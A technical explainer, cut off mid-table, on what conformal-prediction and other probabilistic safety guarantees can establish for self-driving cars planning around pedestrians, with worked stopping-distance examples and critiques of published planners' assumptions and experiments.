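# Safety guarantees for autonomous driving among pedestrians: what probabilistic claims can and cannot establish

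## What a safety guarantee near pedestrians has to state

A safety guarantee for a self-driving car is a proof that the car, under stated conditions, avoids some harmful event. Near pedestrians, that event is usually a collision or coming closer to a person than a set distance. Some guarantees hold in every case that a model of the street allows, while others hold with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Many recent probabilistic guarantees use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a safety margin from a forecasting model's past errors.

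### From sensors to brakes

Most of the industry divides the driving task into modules, according to a survey by Iberraken and Adouane (2023), *Safety of autonomous vehicles*. Perception and localisation software uses sensor signals to locate the car and everyone around it. A predictor, usually a neural network, forecasts where the pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. The survey also describes an "end-to-end" design, in which one learned system converts sensor data directly into control commands. Such a system need not produce forecasts, and if it doesn't, a guarantee based on forecast errors can't be applied to it.

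Pedestrians are hard to forecast partly because no lane constrains them and they can change course within a step. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists documented habits: people slow down or pause at the kerb, start to cross and then retreat, and run forward or step back when a gap closes. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) describes people on streets without signals who pause or change direction after they have begun to cross, and notes that common research datasets come from more orderly places.

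An experiment by Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, shows how little movement alone reveals about what a pedestrian will do next. They took 137 adults who crossed in front of the recording cars of nuScenes, a driving dataset from Singapore and Boston, and trained a model to predict, second by second, whether each person would speed up or slow down. Even with the car's speed, its direction and the time to collision among its inputs, the model was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The sample is small, and the model did not predict how large each change of speed would be, so a wrong answer need not mean a large error in the pedestrian's predicted position.

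Pedestrians also react to the car. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which people set off earlier when a yielding car approached slowly or stopped further back. But *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) reports that, at the same time to collision, more people cross in front of a faster car. A plausible reason is that the faster car is further away. At three seconds to collision, a car is 25 m away at 30 km/h and about 42 m away at 50 km/h. The planner's choice of speed therefore changes the behaviour that the predictor has to forecast.

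### An example crossing

In this example, all the numbers are illustrative. One car drives at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), and one pedestrian stands 1.5 m from its path. The car's software needs 0.3 s to react, and its brakes then slow it at 8 m/s². The engineers kept recordings of 999 earlier crossings out of the predictor's training so that they could measure its errors on them. These recordings are the calibration data. Each recording is one episode, a complete run such as one crossing of an intersection, divided into T time steps.

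The car covers 2.5 m during the reaction delay and another 8.33² / (2 × 8) ≈ 4.3 m while braking, so it needs about 6.8 m and 1.34 s to stop. A pedestrian who sets off at 1.5 m/s enters the path after one second, while the car is still moving. If the car is 6 m away when the pedestrian sets off, it cannot stop before the pedestrian's crossing point. Braking only after the first step is therefore too late, so the planner has to act on a forecast or slow down for everyone standing near the kerb.

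### The five parts

Any guarantee for this crossing has five parts: the event it rules out, its strength, the source of the randomness, the assumptions, and the portion of the system it covers. Its strength is either "always" or "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is the largest probability of failure that the guarantee permits. For example, δ = 0.05 corresponds to a 95 per cent guarantee.

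Take the sentence "the car is safe with 95 per cent probability". It fixes the strength and almost nothing else.

"Safe" could mean no contact, no contact while the car is still moving, or a minimum distance at all times. If the minimum distance is 2 m, a car fails whenever it passes closer than that to a motionless pedestrian, even though nobody is harmed. A car that passes 10 cm away succeeds if the only requirement is no contact. A guarantee must also state the time span it covers. If the probability of failure is 5 per cent at each of ten time steps, the probability of at least one failure during the crossing could be as high as 50 per cent.

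The guarantee also has to specify what its percentage is measured over. Trials might vary in which pedestrian turns up, in how one particular pedestrian moves, in sensor noise, or in which 999 crossings the engineers happened to record. A car could meet a 95 per cent standard over all pedestrians together and do far worse with those who run.

The guarantee also has to state its conditions. It may assume that new pedestrians resemble the recorded ones and that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 6.8 m to 9.4 m. The guarantee must also state which part of the system it covers. A proof about the planner typically assumes that the pedestrian's measured position is correct, so if the camera misses the pedestrian altogether, the car may still hit someone even though the proof is mathematically valid.

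*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) states all five parts for a conformal planner. For collision avoidance, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the car stays at least a set distance from every pedestrian at every step of the episode. The probability is taken over the pedestrians' trajectories, both the recorded ones and the new one. The proof assumes that all these trajectories are independent draws from one distribution, that the car's driving does not alter this distribution, and that the planner finds an admissible plan at every step. It covers the predictor and planner together, for a car that moves exactly as its mathematical model does and is given the pedestrians' current positions.

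That last condition was already a problem in simulation. Lindemann and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA, where the car did not match the simplified model of it, and they loosened the distance constraint so that the planner would always have a solution. Strictly, the theorem does not cover this experiment.

### Three kinds of claim

For a conformal guarantee, engineers run the predictor on the 999 recorded crossings, measure how far each forecast missed, and choose a safety margin large enough to cover most of the misses. The planner then keeps the car that much further from the forecast position. The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing why pedestrians move as they do, but it holds only if the next crossing is of the same kind as the recorded ones. At δ = 0.05, it permits a failure in one crossing out of twenty.

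A worst-case guarantee is a proof, without probabilities, that no behaviour allowed by a stated model leads to the forbidden outcome. The model might cap the pedestrian's speed, and the planner then avoids every position the pedestrian could reach in time. *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (2025) mentions a system that computes the set of reachable positions for each pedestrian and plans around it. This approach makes the car cautious. If the model lets the pedestrian in the example start at 3 m/s without warning, the pedestrian could be in the path after half a second, and the car may not pass at 30 km/h. Lindemann and Deshmukh's tutorial, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, lists excessive caution and difficulty with large systems as drawbacks of existing verification methods.

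A company can calculate a collision rate from miles driven, without proving anything about the planner, by dividing the number of collisions its cars had by the distance they covered. The rate reflects how the complete car performed, including its sensors and brakes, and how real pedestrians reacted to it. But it describes past driving, and it applies to next year only if streets, weather and software stay much the same. Because it is an average over a whole fleet, it is also a poor guide to the risk to a particular pedestrian at a particular kerb.

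### Model predictive control and the chance constraint

Planners with a probabilistic proof commonly use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimisation over a short horizon and applies only the first control from each solution. In the CARLA experiment by Lindemann and colleagues, a car crosses an intersection with four pedestrians in a 30-second run. Twice a second, the software reads the current positions and forecasts the pedestrians' movements over the next five seconds. It then searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that scores best on a measure such as the distance left to the goal, while staying within the car's limits and far enough from pedestrians. The car carries out the first command before the software plans again. Replanning matters because forecasts get less accurate further ahead. A single plan for all 30 seconds, with safety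 margins wide enough for the forecast errors, had no solution.

The safety requirement enters this optimisation as a chance constraint, a condition that has to hold with at least a given probability. In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the car keeps its distance at all steps. In symbols, with xₜ for the car's position at step t, Yₜ for the pedestrian's position and d for the required distance:

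P( ‖xₜ − Yₜ‖ ≥ d for every t from 1 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

Because "for every t" is inside the probability, a violation at any single step makes the whole episode a failure. Many planners use a simpler constraint that bounds the risk at each step separately. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding up these risks gives a valid upper bound for the trajectory but ignores how the steps are related. A pedestrian who surprises the predictor at step 4 will probably still be in the wrong place at step 5, so the true risk over ten steps at 5 per cent each may be much nearer to 5 per cent than to 50. Checking the same movement at finer intervals makes the sum grow without limit, although the real risk stays the same. Because the sum overstates the risk, a planner that relies on it takes long detours or stops moving.

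### Assuming a distribution or measuring errors

A planner cannot check the chance constraint directly, because the true distribution of Yₜ is unknown. The older solution is to assume a distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve). *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) does this for vehicles with linear dynamics. Earlier work had assumed only that the uncertainty stayed within fixed bounds. The 2011 planner keeps the probability of hitting an obstacle or leaving a permitted region below a threshold, and was tested on an aircraft example. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (2020) poses the problem for moving obstacles, again with Gaussian noise. Even with Gaussian noise, the exact probability is generally intractable, so planners use approximations.

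A Gaussian forecast gives every point on the map some probability, however small, of containing the pedestrian. No plan is therefore free of risk, so planners accept any trajectory whose collision probability falls below a threshold, as *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) explains. Assuming a Gaussian is convenient because safety regions can then be calculated from a formula. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the region within k standard deviations of the forecast position contains the pedestrian with probability 1 − exp(−k²/2), which is 39 per cent for k = 1, 86 per cent for k = 2 and 99 per cent for k = 3.

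Real pedestrians' positions do not match these shares. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) tested Social-LSTM, a neural predictor that outputs Gaussians, on pedestrian tracks taken from video of four scenes. Averaged over the scenes, the region that should have held 99 per cent of the true positions held about 89 per cent, so misses were roughly ten times as frequent as the formula implies. The share was lowest, at about 82 per cent, in the scene called ETH, where they attribute the poor forecasts to the small amount of training data. In the best scene, the region held about 97 per cent.

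The smallest region had the opposite error, holding about 54 per cent instead of 39. Enlarging every region by the same factor would therefore not fix the forecasts, because the errors are not Gaussian. Many are small, and too many are very large. These results are for the easy case, in which the training and test data came from the same scenes.

De Groot and colleagues drop the assumption that the predictions follow a bell curve. Their planner samples trajectories from the predictor's distribution and plans from those samples, so the distribution can take any form, including one with separate peaks for "crosses" and "waits". They add that when a prediction model has estimated the distribution, the guarantee applies to that estimate. If the predictor gives a sudden step into the road a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the true figure is 1 in 50, the planner can satisfy its risk limit under the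 estimate while the actual risk exceeds that limit.

Lindemann and colleagues note that earlier planners like theirs had valid guarantees only under strong assumptions about the predictor or the pedestrians' distribution. Conformal prediction is appealing because it does not require a Gaussian distribution or an accurate network. It sets the safety margin by comparing forecasts with what pedestrians then did, so a poor predictor makes the margin wide instead of making the stated probability false. It does require enough recorded crossings, drawn from the same distribution as the new one.

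Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object on the second point because the method needs separate data for training, calibration and testing, and real pedestrian datasets are often too small to divide this way. They also point out that adding a margin afterwards does not improve the forecasts, and would rather train the predictor to produce accurate uncertainty estimates from the start. Their training method raised the average share of outcomes inside the 99 per cent region from about 89 to about 94 per cent, which is still below the target and comes without a proof.

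## How a conformal planner turns past errors into a safety margin

A conformal planner uses its calibration data to estimate how far a pedestrian might be from the forecast position. Split conformal prediction sorts past forecast errors and picks one of them as this distance. The "split" separates calibration data from training data, because a network's errors on its own training data tend to be too small. The original form of conformal prediction required training a new model for every calibration example, which is impractical for neural networks, as Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues explain in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023).

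### Sorting the errors

For each of the 999 recorded crossings, the engineers use the predictor to forecast the pedestrian's position one second ahead, then measure the distance between the forecast and the true position. This distance is the nonconformity score. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and, for δ = 0.05, take the 950th. If that score is 0.8 m, the prediction region for the next pedestrian is a disc of radius 0.8 m around the forecast, and it contains the true position with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

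The proof ranks the new crossing's unknown score among the 999 recorded ones, from smallest to largest. If the new crossing is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it lands in the first 950 with probability 950/1,000. In that case, at most 949 recorded scores are smaller, so the new score cannot exceed the 950th smallest recorded score. Ties can only raise the probability that the new score stays within this bound.

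For n recorded episodes, with R for the new score and ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up, the rule is:

C = the p-th smallest recorded score, where p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

P( R ≤ C ) ≥ 1 − δ

The argument uses neither the network's design nor the shape of the error distribution, which is why a poor predictor only widens the region.

The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. With 18 recordings, a region based on the largest error falls just short of 95 per cent coverage, because a nineteenth error exceeds all 18 earlier ones with probability 1/19, or 5.3 per cent. The formula therefore requires the 19th smallest score, but there are only 18. Lindemann and colleagues handle this case by appending an infinite score to the list. The region then becomes the whole plane, so it is certain to contain the pedestrian but impossible for a car to avoid.

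A finite radius therefore requires p ≤ n, which is the same as δ ≥ 1/(n + 1). With 999 recorded crossings, the smallest failure probability the data can support is 1 in 1,000, and the radius is then the largest recorded error. At δ = 0.0005, the rank is 1,000 and the radius is infinite. A better predictor does not lower the smallest possible δ, because the new crossing still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a larger error than any recorded, and the recordings do not limit how much larger. A claim of one failure in a million crossings would need at least 999,999 recorded crossings.

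### Covering every step

The car fails if it comes too close to a pedestrian at any step, so the planner needs a region for every step. Errors at successive steps of the same crossing depend on each other and are not exchangeable. Lindemann and colleagues therefore treat a complete episode as one data point and sort the errors separately for each step. If several pedestrians are present, the score at a step can be the largest error among them.

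To make all T regions hold at once, the planner divides the allowed failure probability δ equally, so that each step's region fails with probability at most δ/T. By the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one region fails is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most δ. All T regions therefore hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

The division pushes the rank towards the end of the list. For 999 recorded crossings and δ = 0.05:

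| Steps T | Failure probability per step | Rank of the chosen error | Recorded errors above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 995 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 998 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 999 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.083% | 1,000 | no finite radius |

When the car plans ten steps ahead, the fifth-largest recorded forecast error sets the margin, so a few unusual crossings determine how cautiously it drives. Beyond 50 steps, the method cannot give a finite margin, however accurate the forecasts are.

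### From a radius to a plan

If the car must stay a distance d from the pedestrian and the region at step t has radius Cₜ, the planner tightens the constraint and requires the car to stay d + Cₜ from the forecast position. Whenever the region contains the pedestrian, the pedestrian is at most Cₜ from the forecast position, so the car is at least d from the pedestrian. Lindemann and colleagues prove this for any safety measure that changes by at most L metres when the pedestrian's position changes by one metre. The added margin is L times the radius, and L is 1 for plain distance.

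Suppose that d is 0.5 m in the example and the pedestrian is forecast to stay 1.5 m from the path. With a radius of 0.8 m, the forecast distance must be at least 1.3 m, so the car may drive past at 30 km/h. If the crossing has ten steps and the 995th smallest error is 1.3 m, the required distance grows to 1.8 m, and the car must slow down or steer away from the same pedestrian.

Lindemann and colleagues prove two theorems about such planners. The open-loop theorem covers a car that plans the whole episode at the start, using forecasts made at time 0 for steps 1 to T, and never revises the plan. With probability at least 1 − δ, all T regions contain the pedestrians' true positions, and whenever they do, the tightened constraint keeps the car far enough away at every step. The only further requirement is that a plan satisfying this constraint exists at time 0.

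The closed-loop theorem covers MPC, which carries out only the first control of each plan. The car's position at step t + 1 satisfies the constraint built on the forecast from step t, so the proof uses the one-step-ahead region from each round of planning. With probability at least 1 − δ, all T of these regions contain the pedestrians' true positions, and the car keeps its distance throughout if the optimisation is feasible (has a solution) at every step.

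The closed-loop guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the car always has an admissible plan left, because the proof does not use forecasts for two or five seconds ahead. If a step lasts half a second, as in the CARLA experiment, a margin around the pedestrian's position half a second from now does little for a car that needs 1.34 s to stop.

Both theorems also apply only at the planner's time steps. At 30 km/h and two steps a second, the example car travels about 4.2 m between checks. It could satisfy a 1.3 m constraint just before the pedestrian and again just after, but violate it in between. Shorter steps reduce the distance between checks, but under the union bound each extra step widens the margin.

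### One score for the whole episode

The union bound overstates the risk more when misses at different steps tend to occur together. With a 0.5 per cent chance of a miss at each of ten steps, the bound on the chance of at least one miss is 5 per cent. If the misses were independent, the actual chance would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 per cent, so the bound would be nearly exact. If they always occurred together, the chance would be only 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the bound, and the planner's safety margin would be larger than necessary. Pedestrian forecasts are closer to the second case, because one surprise usually causes misses at several steps.

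Tonkens, Sun and colleagues, in *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments Leveraging Conformal Prediction*, measured the cost on recorded pedestrian tracks from places such as universities, shops and railway stations. They forecast 12 steps, or 4.8 seconds, and aimed for 90 per cent coverage of the whole track. The union bound gave 98.4 per cent, with regions adding up to about 404 m² per track. They then estimated how the errors at different steps vary together, using a function called a copula, and reached 92.6 per cent with half the area. (They describe the union bound as assuming independent errors, which is a mistake: it holds under any dependence, and that is why it can be so loose.)

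In 1,000 simulated scenes with five pedestrians each, the planner collided in 0.8 per cent of cases with the union bound, 1.1 per cent with the copula and 37.7 per cent with the bare forecasts. Both conformal planners were far below the 10 per cent failure rate they were allowed, but they left the robot farther from its goal. It ended on average 9.5 m away with the union bound and 5.8 m away with the copula, compared with 0.6 m with the bare forecasts. These were open-loop plans, so they had to allow for the wide prediction regions of long forecasts.

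A simpler way to avoid the union bound is to give each episode a single score, its largest error over all steps. The engineers sort 999 of these scores from smallest to largest, take the 950th, and use it as a radius that holds at every step at once. The smallest possible δ is again 1/(n + 1), whatever the number of steps. But errors grow with time, so the largest error usually comes at the last step. If the 950th score is 1.4 m, the first step also gets a radius of 1.4 m, even if forecasts for that step hardly ever miss by more than 0.3 m.

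Cleaveland and colleagues fix this with weights. Their score is

R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T)

where Rₜ is the error at step t and αₜ its weight. If C is the conformal quantile of this score, the radius at step t is C/αₜ. Late steps get small weights and wide regions, and early steps get large weights and narrow ones. They choose the weights by an optimisation that makes C as small as possible while the weights add up to one.

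The weights have to come from separate data. If the engineers tuned them on the same crossings they later sort, those crossings' scores would be too small, and the new crossing would no longer be exchangeable with them. In the example, they could use 200 of the 999 recordings to set the weights and sort the remaining 799, taking the 760th smallest score. That leaves 39 larger scores, so no single odd crossing has much influence. If the resulting radius at one second is 0.9 m, the required distance is 1.4 m and the car may pass the pedestrian again, even though the street and the predictor are the same as before.

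### What the 2023 experiments support

Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner, which uses the union bound, in two simulations. In the first, a mobile robot moved among three pedestrians generated by ORCA, a program that makes simulated walkers avoid one another. They used 2,000 episodes for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, each with 20 steps of an eighth of a second. With δ = 0.05, the target was for the regions forecast at time 0 to contain the pedestrians at all 20 steps in at least 95 per cent of episodes. The regions did so in 498 of the 500 test episodes, or 99.6 per cent.

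This is a count of correct regions, which the open-loop theorem requires, rather than of avoided collisions. The excess over 95 per cent again comes from the conservatism of the union bound. Replanning offset part of the resulting loss in performance. The average value of the cost function, which penalised high speeds and so also long routes, fell from 414 for the open-loop plan to 367 for MPC.

The second experiment is the CARLA intersection with four pedestrians, who walked between random points at random speeds. It used 1,000 episodes for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. In one of the 100 test episodes, the car came closer to a pedestrian than the required distance. Lindemann and colleagues write that this confirms the closed-loop theorem, but the experiment departs from the theorem in three places.

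The planner replanned 60 times in each 30-second run, but its margins were calculated for T = 30 because there were too few calibration episodes. Each one-step region therefore has a failure probability of 0.05/30, and over 60 steps the union bound is 10 per cent, not 5. By the formula, 1,500 episodes would have been just enough for T = 60, but the radius would then have been the largest recorded error. With T = 30, it could be the second largest.

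For each forecast horizon, such as two seconds ahead, they also calculated a separate radius at each planning step, found the values similar, and kept the smallest. The proof would hold with the largest. Using the smallest seems to have done little harm, since 99.985 per cent of the one-step regions held, against the 99.83 per cent that the theory requires.

The most serious departure is that Lindemann and colleagues loosened the distance constraint by adding slack variables, which let the optimiser break the constraint in exchange for a penalty. The resulting plan may pass closer to the pedestrian than the margin allows. The proof then fails, because the car may be too close even if the pedestrian stays inside the predicted region. They don't report how often the planner used the slack.

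Without the theorem, the 100 runs are an ordinary safety test. One violation in 100 independent runs gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 4.7 per cent on the true violation rate, just under the 5 per cent target. A second violation would have raised the bound to 6.2 per cent. The test therefore narrowly supports a 95 per cent safety claim for this simulated intersection and these simulated walkers. Five or fewer violations would not have confirmed the theorem, although the paper implies they would. The theorem limits a probability, and a car with a true violation rate of exactly 5 per cent would have more than five violations in about 38 per cent of such tests.

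### When no plan exists

Suppose the example car is 7.5 m from the crossing point and the forecast is that the pedestrian will wait. Half a second later, the car is about 3.3 m away and the pedestrian has moved 0.3 m towards the road, which is within a one-step region of, say, 0.4 m. But the predictor now forecasts a crossing. The car needs 6.8 m to stop, and there may be no combination of steering and braking that satisfies the new constraint. The car can therefore be left without an admissible plan even though no one-step region has failed and nothing has counted towards the permitted 5 per cent.

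The closed-loop theorem excludes this case by assumption. Without the assumption, the proof still shows something. If a run is feasible throughout and the car nevertheless comes too close, at least one region must have failed, so

P( feasible throughout and unsafe ) ≤ δ

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers only crossings that are feasible throughout. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 crossings are. With δ = 0.05, the bound permits 50 unsafe crossings, and all of them may be among those 800. The probability of an unsafe outcome given a feasible run can therefore reach δ/P(feasible), which is 6.25 per cent here and would be 10 per cent if only half the runs were feasible. In the 800-crossing example, the 200 infeasible crossings have no guarantee, so the only proven limit on unsafe crossings overall is 250 in 1,000. Infeasible runs are also likely to be the dangerous ones, because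 the optimisation tends to fail when a pedestrian moves unexpectedly.

Lindemann and colleagues consider feasibility a reasonable assumption as long as the pedestrian's position at the end of the planning horizon changes little from one step to the next. They add that the region for any fixed moment usually shrinks as that moment approaches. But its centre can also move, so the smaller disc can cover ground that the larger one left free. This happens when the pedestrian is first forecast to wait and then to cross.

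Guarantees for newer planners often still require the planning problem to have a solution at every step. *When Environments Shift* (2026) adapts conformal MPC to changed conditions, and its closed-loop theorem has this requirement. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) also lists feasibility among its conditions. Its planner uses computationally intensive predictors for high-risk pedestrians and leaves pedestrians with negligible estimated risk out of the constraints, so the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose risk the planner wrongly estimates as negligible.

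### Keeping the old forecasts

Control engineers want recursive feasibility, the property that a solution at the start implies a solution at every later step. The standard proof takes the old plan, drops the completed step and adds a safe final step. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses this argument for a system disturbed by random noise. Its constraints for each future moment are fixed in advance, so the old plan still satisfies them. Around pedestrians, every new forecast changes the constraints. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, call recursive feasibility an open problem in this setting, except for planners with a shrinking horizon, which plan to the end of the episode at every step.

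*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) solves that case. Its planner keeps every region it has calculated for each future step. At step 5, it has six discs for the pedestrian's position at step 10, from the forecasts made at steps 0 to 5. The car's planned position at step 10 only needs to be far enough from one of them.

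Staying d clear of any single disc is enough to stay d clear of the pedestrian because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pedestrian is inside every disc. To get that joint coverage, the method uses one score per episode, the maximum error over every pair of a forecasting time and a forecast time. Each error is first divided by the largest error for the same pair in the training data, so that long forecasts don't dominate. With 20 steps there are 210 pairs, and using a union bound instead at δ = 0.05 would need about 4,200 calibration episodes just to make the regions finite.

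The planner is recursively feasible because each new forecast adds one more disc to choose from, so the set of permitted positions never shrinks. The rest of the old plan remains admissible, and since the horizon ends at step T, the planner doesn't need to find an extra step. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses a similar score over all past predictions to obtain feasibility with a chosen probability, for tasks written as logical formulas over time.

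Stamouli and colleagues compared their planner with the 2023 one on a small robot among three ORCA pedestrians, over 2.5 seconds and with δ = 0.1. In the episode they show, the older planner classified the target as safe at step 0 but unsafe at step 2, and had no solution from then on. The new planner reached the target. Its regions held in 973 of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 984 for the older planner's wider regions. Both figures are far above 90 per cent, which is normal for the older planner's union bound. But the new planner uses a single maximum score calibrated on 610 episodes, which should give coverage within about three points of 90 per cent. Perhaps the test episodes were easier to forecast than the calibration episodes.

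The theorem still requires a plan at time 0 that runs to the end of the episode and avoids the regions, which are widest for the last steps. This may be realistic for 2.5 seconds. For the 30-second CARLA run, no such plan existed with the union-bound regions, and it is unclear whether narrower regions would have helped.

If the pedestrian does something unexpected enough, the new disc may lie so far from an old one that the two don't overlap even after adding d to each radius. Every position is then far enough from at least one of them, so the constraint no longer forbids anything near that pedestrian at that moment. The proof still holds, because at least one disc must be wrong and the episode therefore counts among the failures that the guarantee allows with probability δ. But the theorem doesn't require the car to brake, so a car that relied on the constraint alone could continue with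 its old plan towards a person who has visibly stepped out.

### Adjusting the confidence

Another response to infeasibility is to lower the confidence until a plan exists. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) let the planner choose a confidence level for each step. The confidence at each point on a grid is the share of calibration errors no larger than the distance from that point to the nearest predicted obstacle. If 980 of the 999 errors for that moment are at most 1 m, a point 1 m from the nearest predicted obstacle gets a confidence of 98 per cent. The planner then searches for a route that balances travel time against confidence and keeps confidence at or above a set minimum.

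The union bound gives the guarantee for the whole route:

P( safe at every step ) ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − cₜ)

Ten steps with a 99.5 per cent safety guarantee each give a 95 per cent guarantee overall. Unlike slack variables, this approach makes the loss of safety visible. A planner that can find only a route with a 70 per cent guarantee could report that figure, and the engineers could decide that the car should stop instead.

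Two details make the stated confidence less reliable. The share of calibration errors leaves out the "+ 1", so a spot whose distance exceeds every recorded error gets a confidence of 100 per cent, even though 999 recordings support at most 99.9 per cent. That is easy to correct, but the second problem is harder. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for a confidence level chosen in advance, and this planner chooses its levels after seeing the forecast. If it accepts low confidence mainly on narrow, crowded streets, and forecasts are worse on those streets, the true failure rate there can be well above the stated one.

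One version of conformal prediction allows the confidence level to be chosen after seeing the data. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this version replaces the ranking of scores with e-values, which are non-negative quantities whose expected value is at most one. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the resulting guarantee, which is that the ratio of the true miss rate to the stated one is at most one on average. For example, a planner could state a miss rate of 1 per cent in half its crossings and miss 1.5 per cent of the time there, as long as it stated 10 per cent in the other half and missed no more than 5 per cent of the time. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) fixes the size of the region first and derives the confidence level from it, which is close to the situation of a car with 1.5 m of room. However, Liang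 and colleagues use ordinary quantiles, so this guarantee does not apply to their planner.

A second proposed planner, for driving with live sensor data, uses a confidence level that falls steadily over the planning horizon, for instance from 99 per cent for the next step to 90 per cent for the last. The car carries out only the first part of each plan, where the confidence is highest, and then plans again. The lower confidence at later steps makes long plans easier to find without reducing the safety margin for the next movement. As with the 2023 planner, though, that margin helps only if the car can still find a plan at the following step.

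This second planner also widens its margins after a miss and narrows them after a success, but without using the calibration data. Its guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses. With a 5 per cent target, about 50 misses in 1,000 steps would satisfy the guarantee, even if they all occurred during the same few crossings. Liang and colleagues illustrate both planners with individual simulated runs and give no failure rates over repeated trials.

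## What the stated percentage is a probability of

Suppose the engineers take the 950th smallest of their 999 errors, 0.8 m, and use it as the safety radius in every car of a fleet. The "95 per cent" attached to this radius could mean any of three things.

Marginal coverage is an average over every set of 999 crossings the engineers might have recorded and every new crossing. Calibration-conditional coverage is the share of new crossings that the installed radius covers, given the 999 recordings the engineers made. Conditional coverage is the probability that the region contains the pedestrian in one situation, such as a person of a certain height standing 1.5 m from the path of a car travelling at 30 km/h.

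A 95 per cent guarantee from split conformal prediction applies only to marginal coverage. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) set a margin for a robot that does not move exactly as its model predicts. They point out that the resulting probability is an average over planning problems and "not a per-task guarantee".

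### One set of recordings for the whole fleet

The marginal guarantee averages over the possible sets of 999 recordings, but a company collects only one set. If that set happens to contain few surprising pedestrians, the 950th error is too small, and every car uses it until the engineers recalibrate.

If the crossings are independent and the errors vary continuously, we can calculate the size of this effect. Let F(r) be the share of all crossings with a forecast error of at most r. For a randomly recorded error R, F(R) is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the error distribution. The coverage of the installed radius therefore has the same distribution as the 950th smallest of 999 independent uniform random numbers, which is Beta(950, 50). Its mean is 0.95 and its standard deviation is about 0.007.

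About 19 in 20 calibration sets give a true coverage between 93.6 and 96.3 per cent, and nearly half give less than 95 per cent. At 93.6 per cent, a fleet would have 64,000 misses in a million crossings, compared with 50,000 at 95 per cent.

The spread matters more when δ is small. To claim a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the engineers have to use the largest of their 999 errors. The true miss rate then exceeds the claimed one with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37 per cent. In one calibration set out of twenty, it is at least 3 in 1,000.

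A two-level guarantee limits the chance of such an unlucky set:

P( coverage of the installed radius ≥ 1 − δ ) ≥ 1 − β

The outer probability is over calibration sets, and β is the largest permitted chance of drawing one that gives too little coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how to obtain this guarantee by choosing a higher rank. For δ = β = 0.05, the engineers should set the radius to the 961st smallest of the 999 recorded errors instead of the 950th. The 961st has 38 errors above it, so this radius is too small only if 38 or fewer errors lie above the true 95 per cent point. On average about 50 do, and the binomial distribution gives a probability of 4.4 per cent that 38 or fewer do.

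Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calculate how many recordings this requires. With β = 0.05, a finite radius needs at least 59 recordings for δ = 0.05 and 2,995 for δ = 0.001. The marginal guarantee needs only 19 and 999.

They also compared the two guarantees on 49,787 recorded trajectories of vehicles, not pedestrians, from nuScenes. They predicted each vehicle's path by holding its speed and heading constant for six seconds, and used the error in the final position as the score. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 1,000 trajectories for calibration and measured coverage on the rest, with δ = β = 0.1. One method used the ordinary conformal rank. The other three used higher ranks, calculated either exactly from the binomial distribution or from simpler inequalities that give a higher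 rank than necessary.

| Rule for the rank | Mean coverage | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 90.1% | 55.4% | 24.0 m |
| Exact binomial | 91.2% | 89.0% | 24.8 m |
| Bernstein's inequality | 92.7% | 99.7% | 26.2 m |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 93.4% | 100% | 26.8 m |

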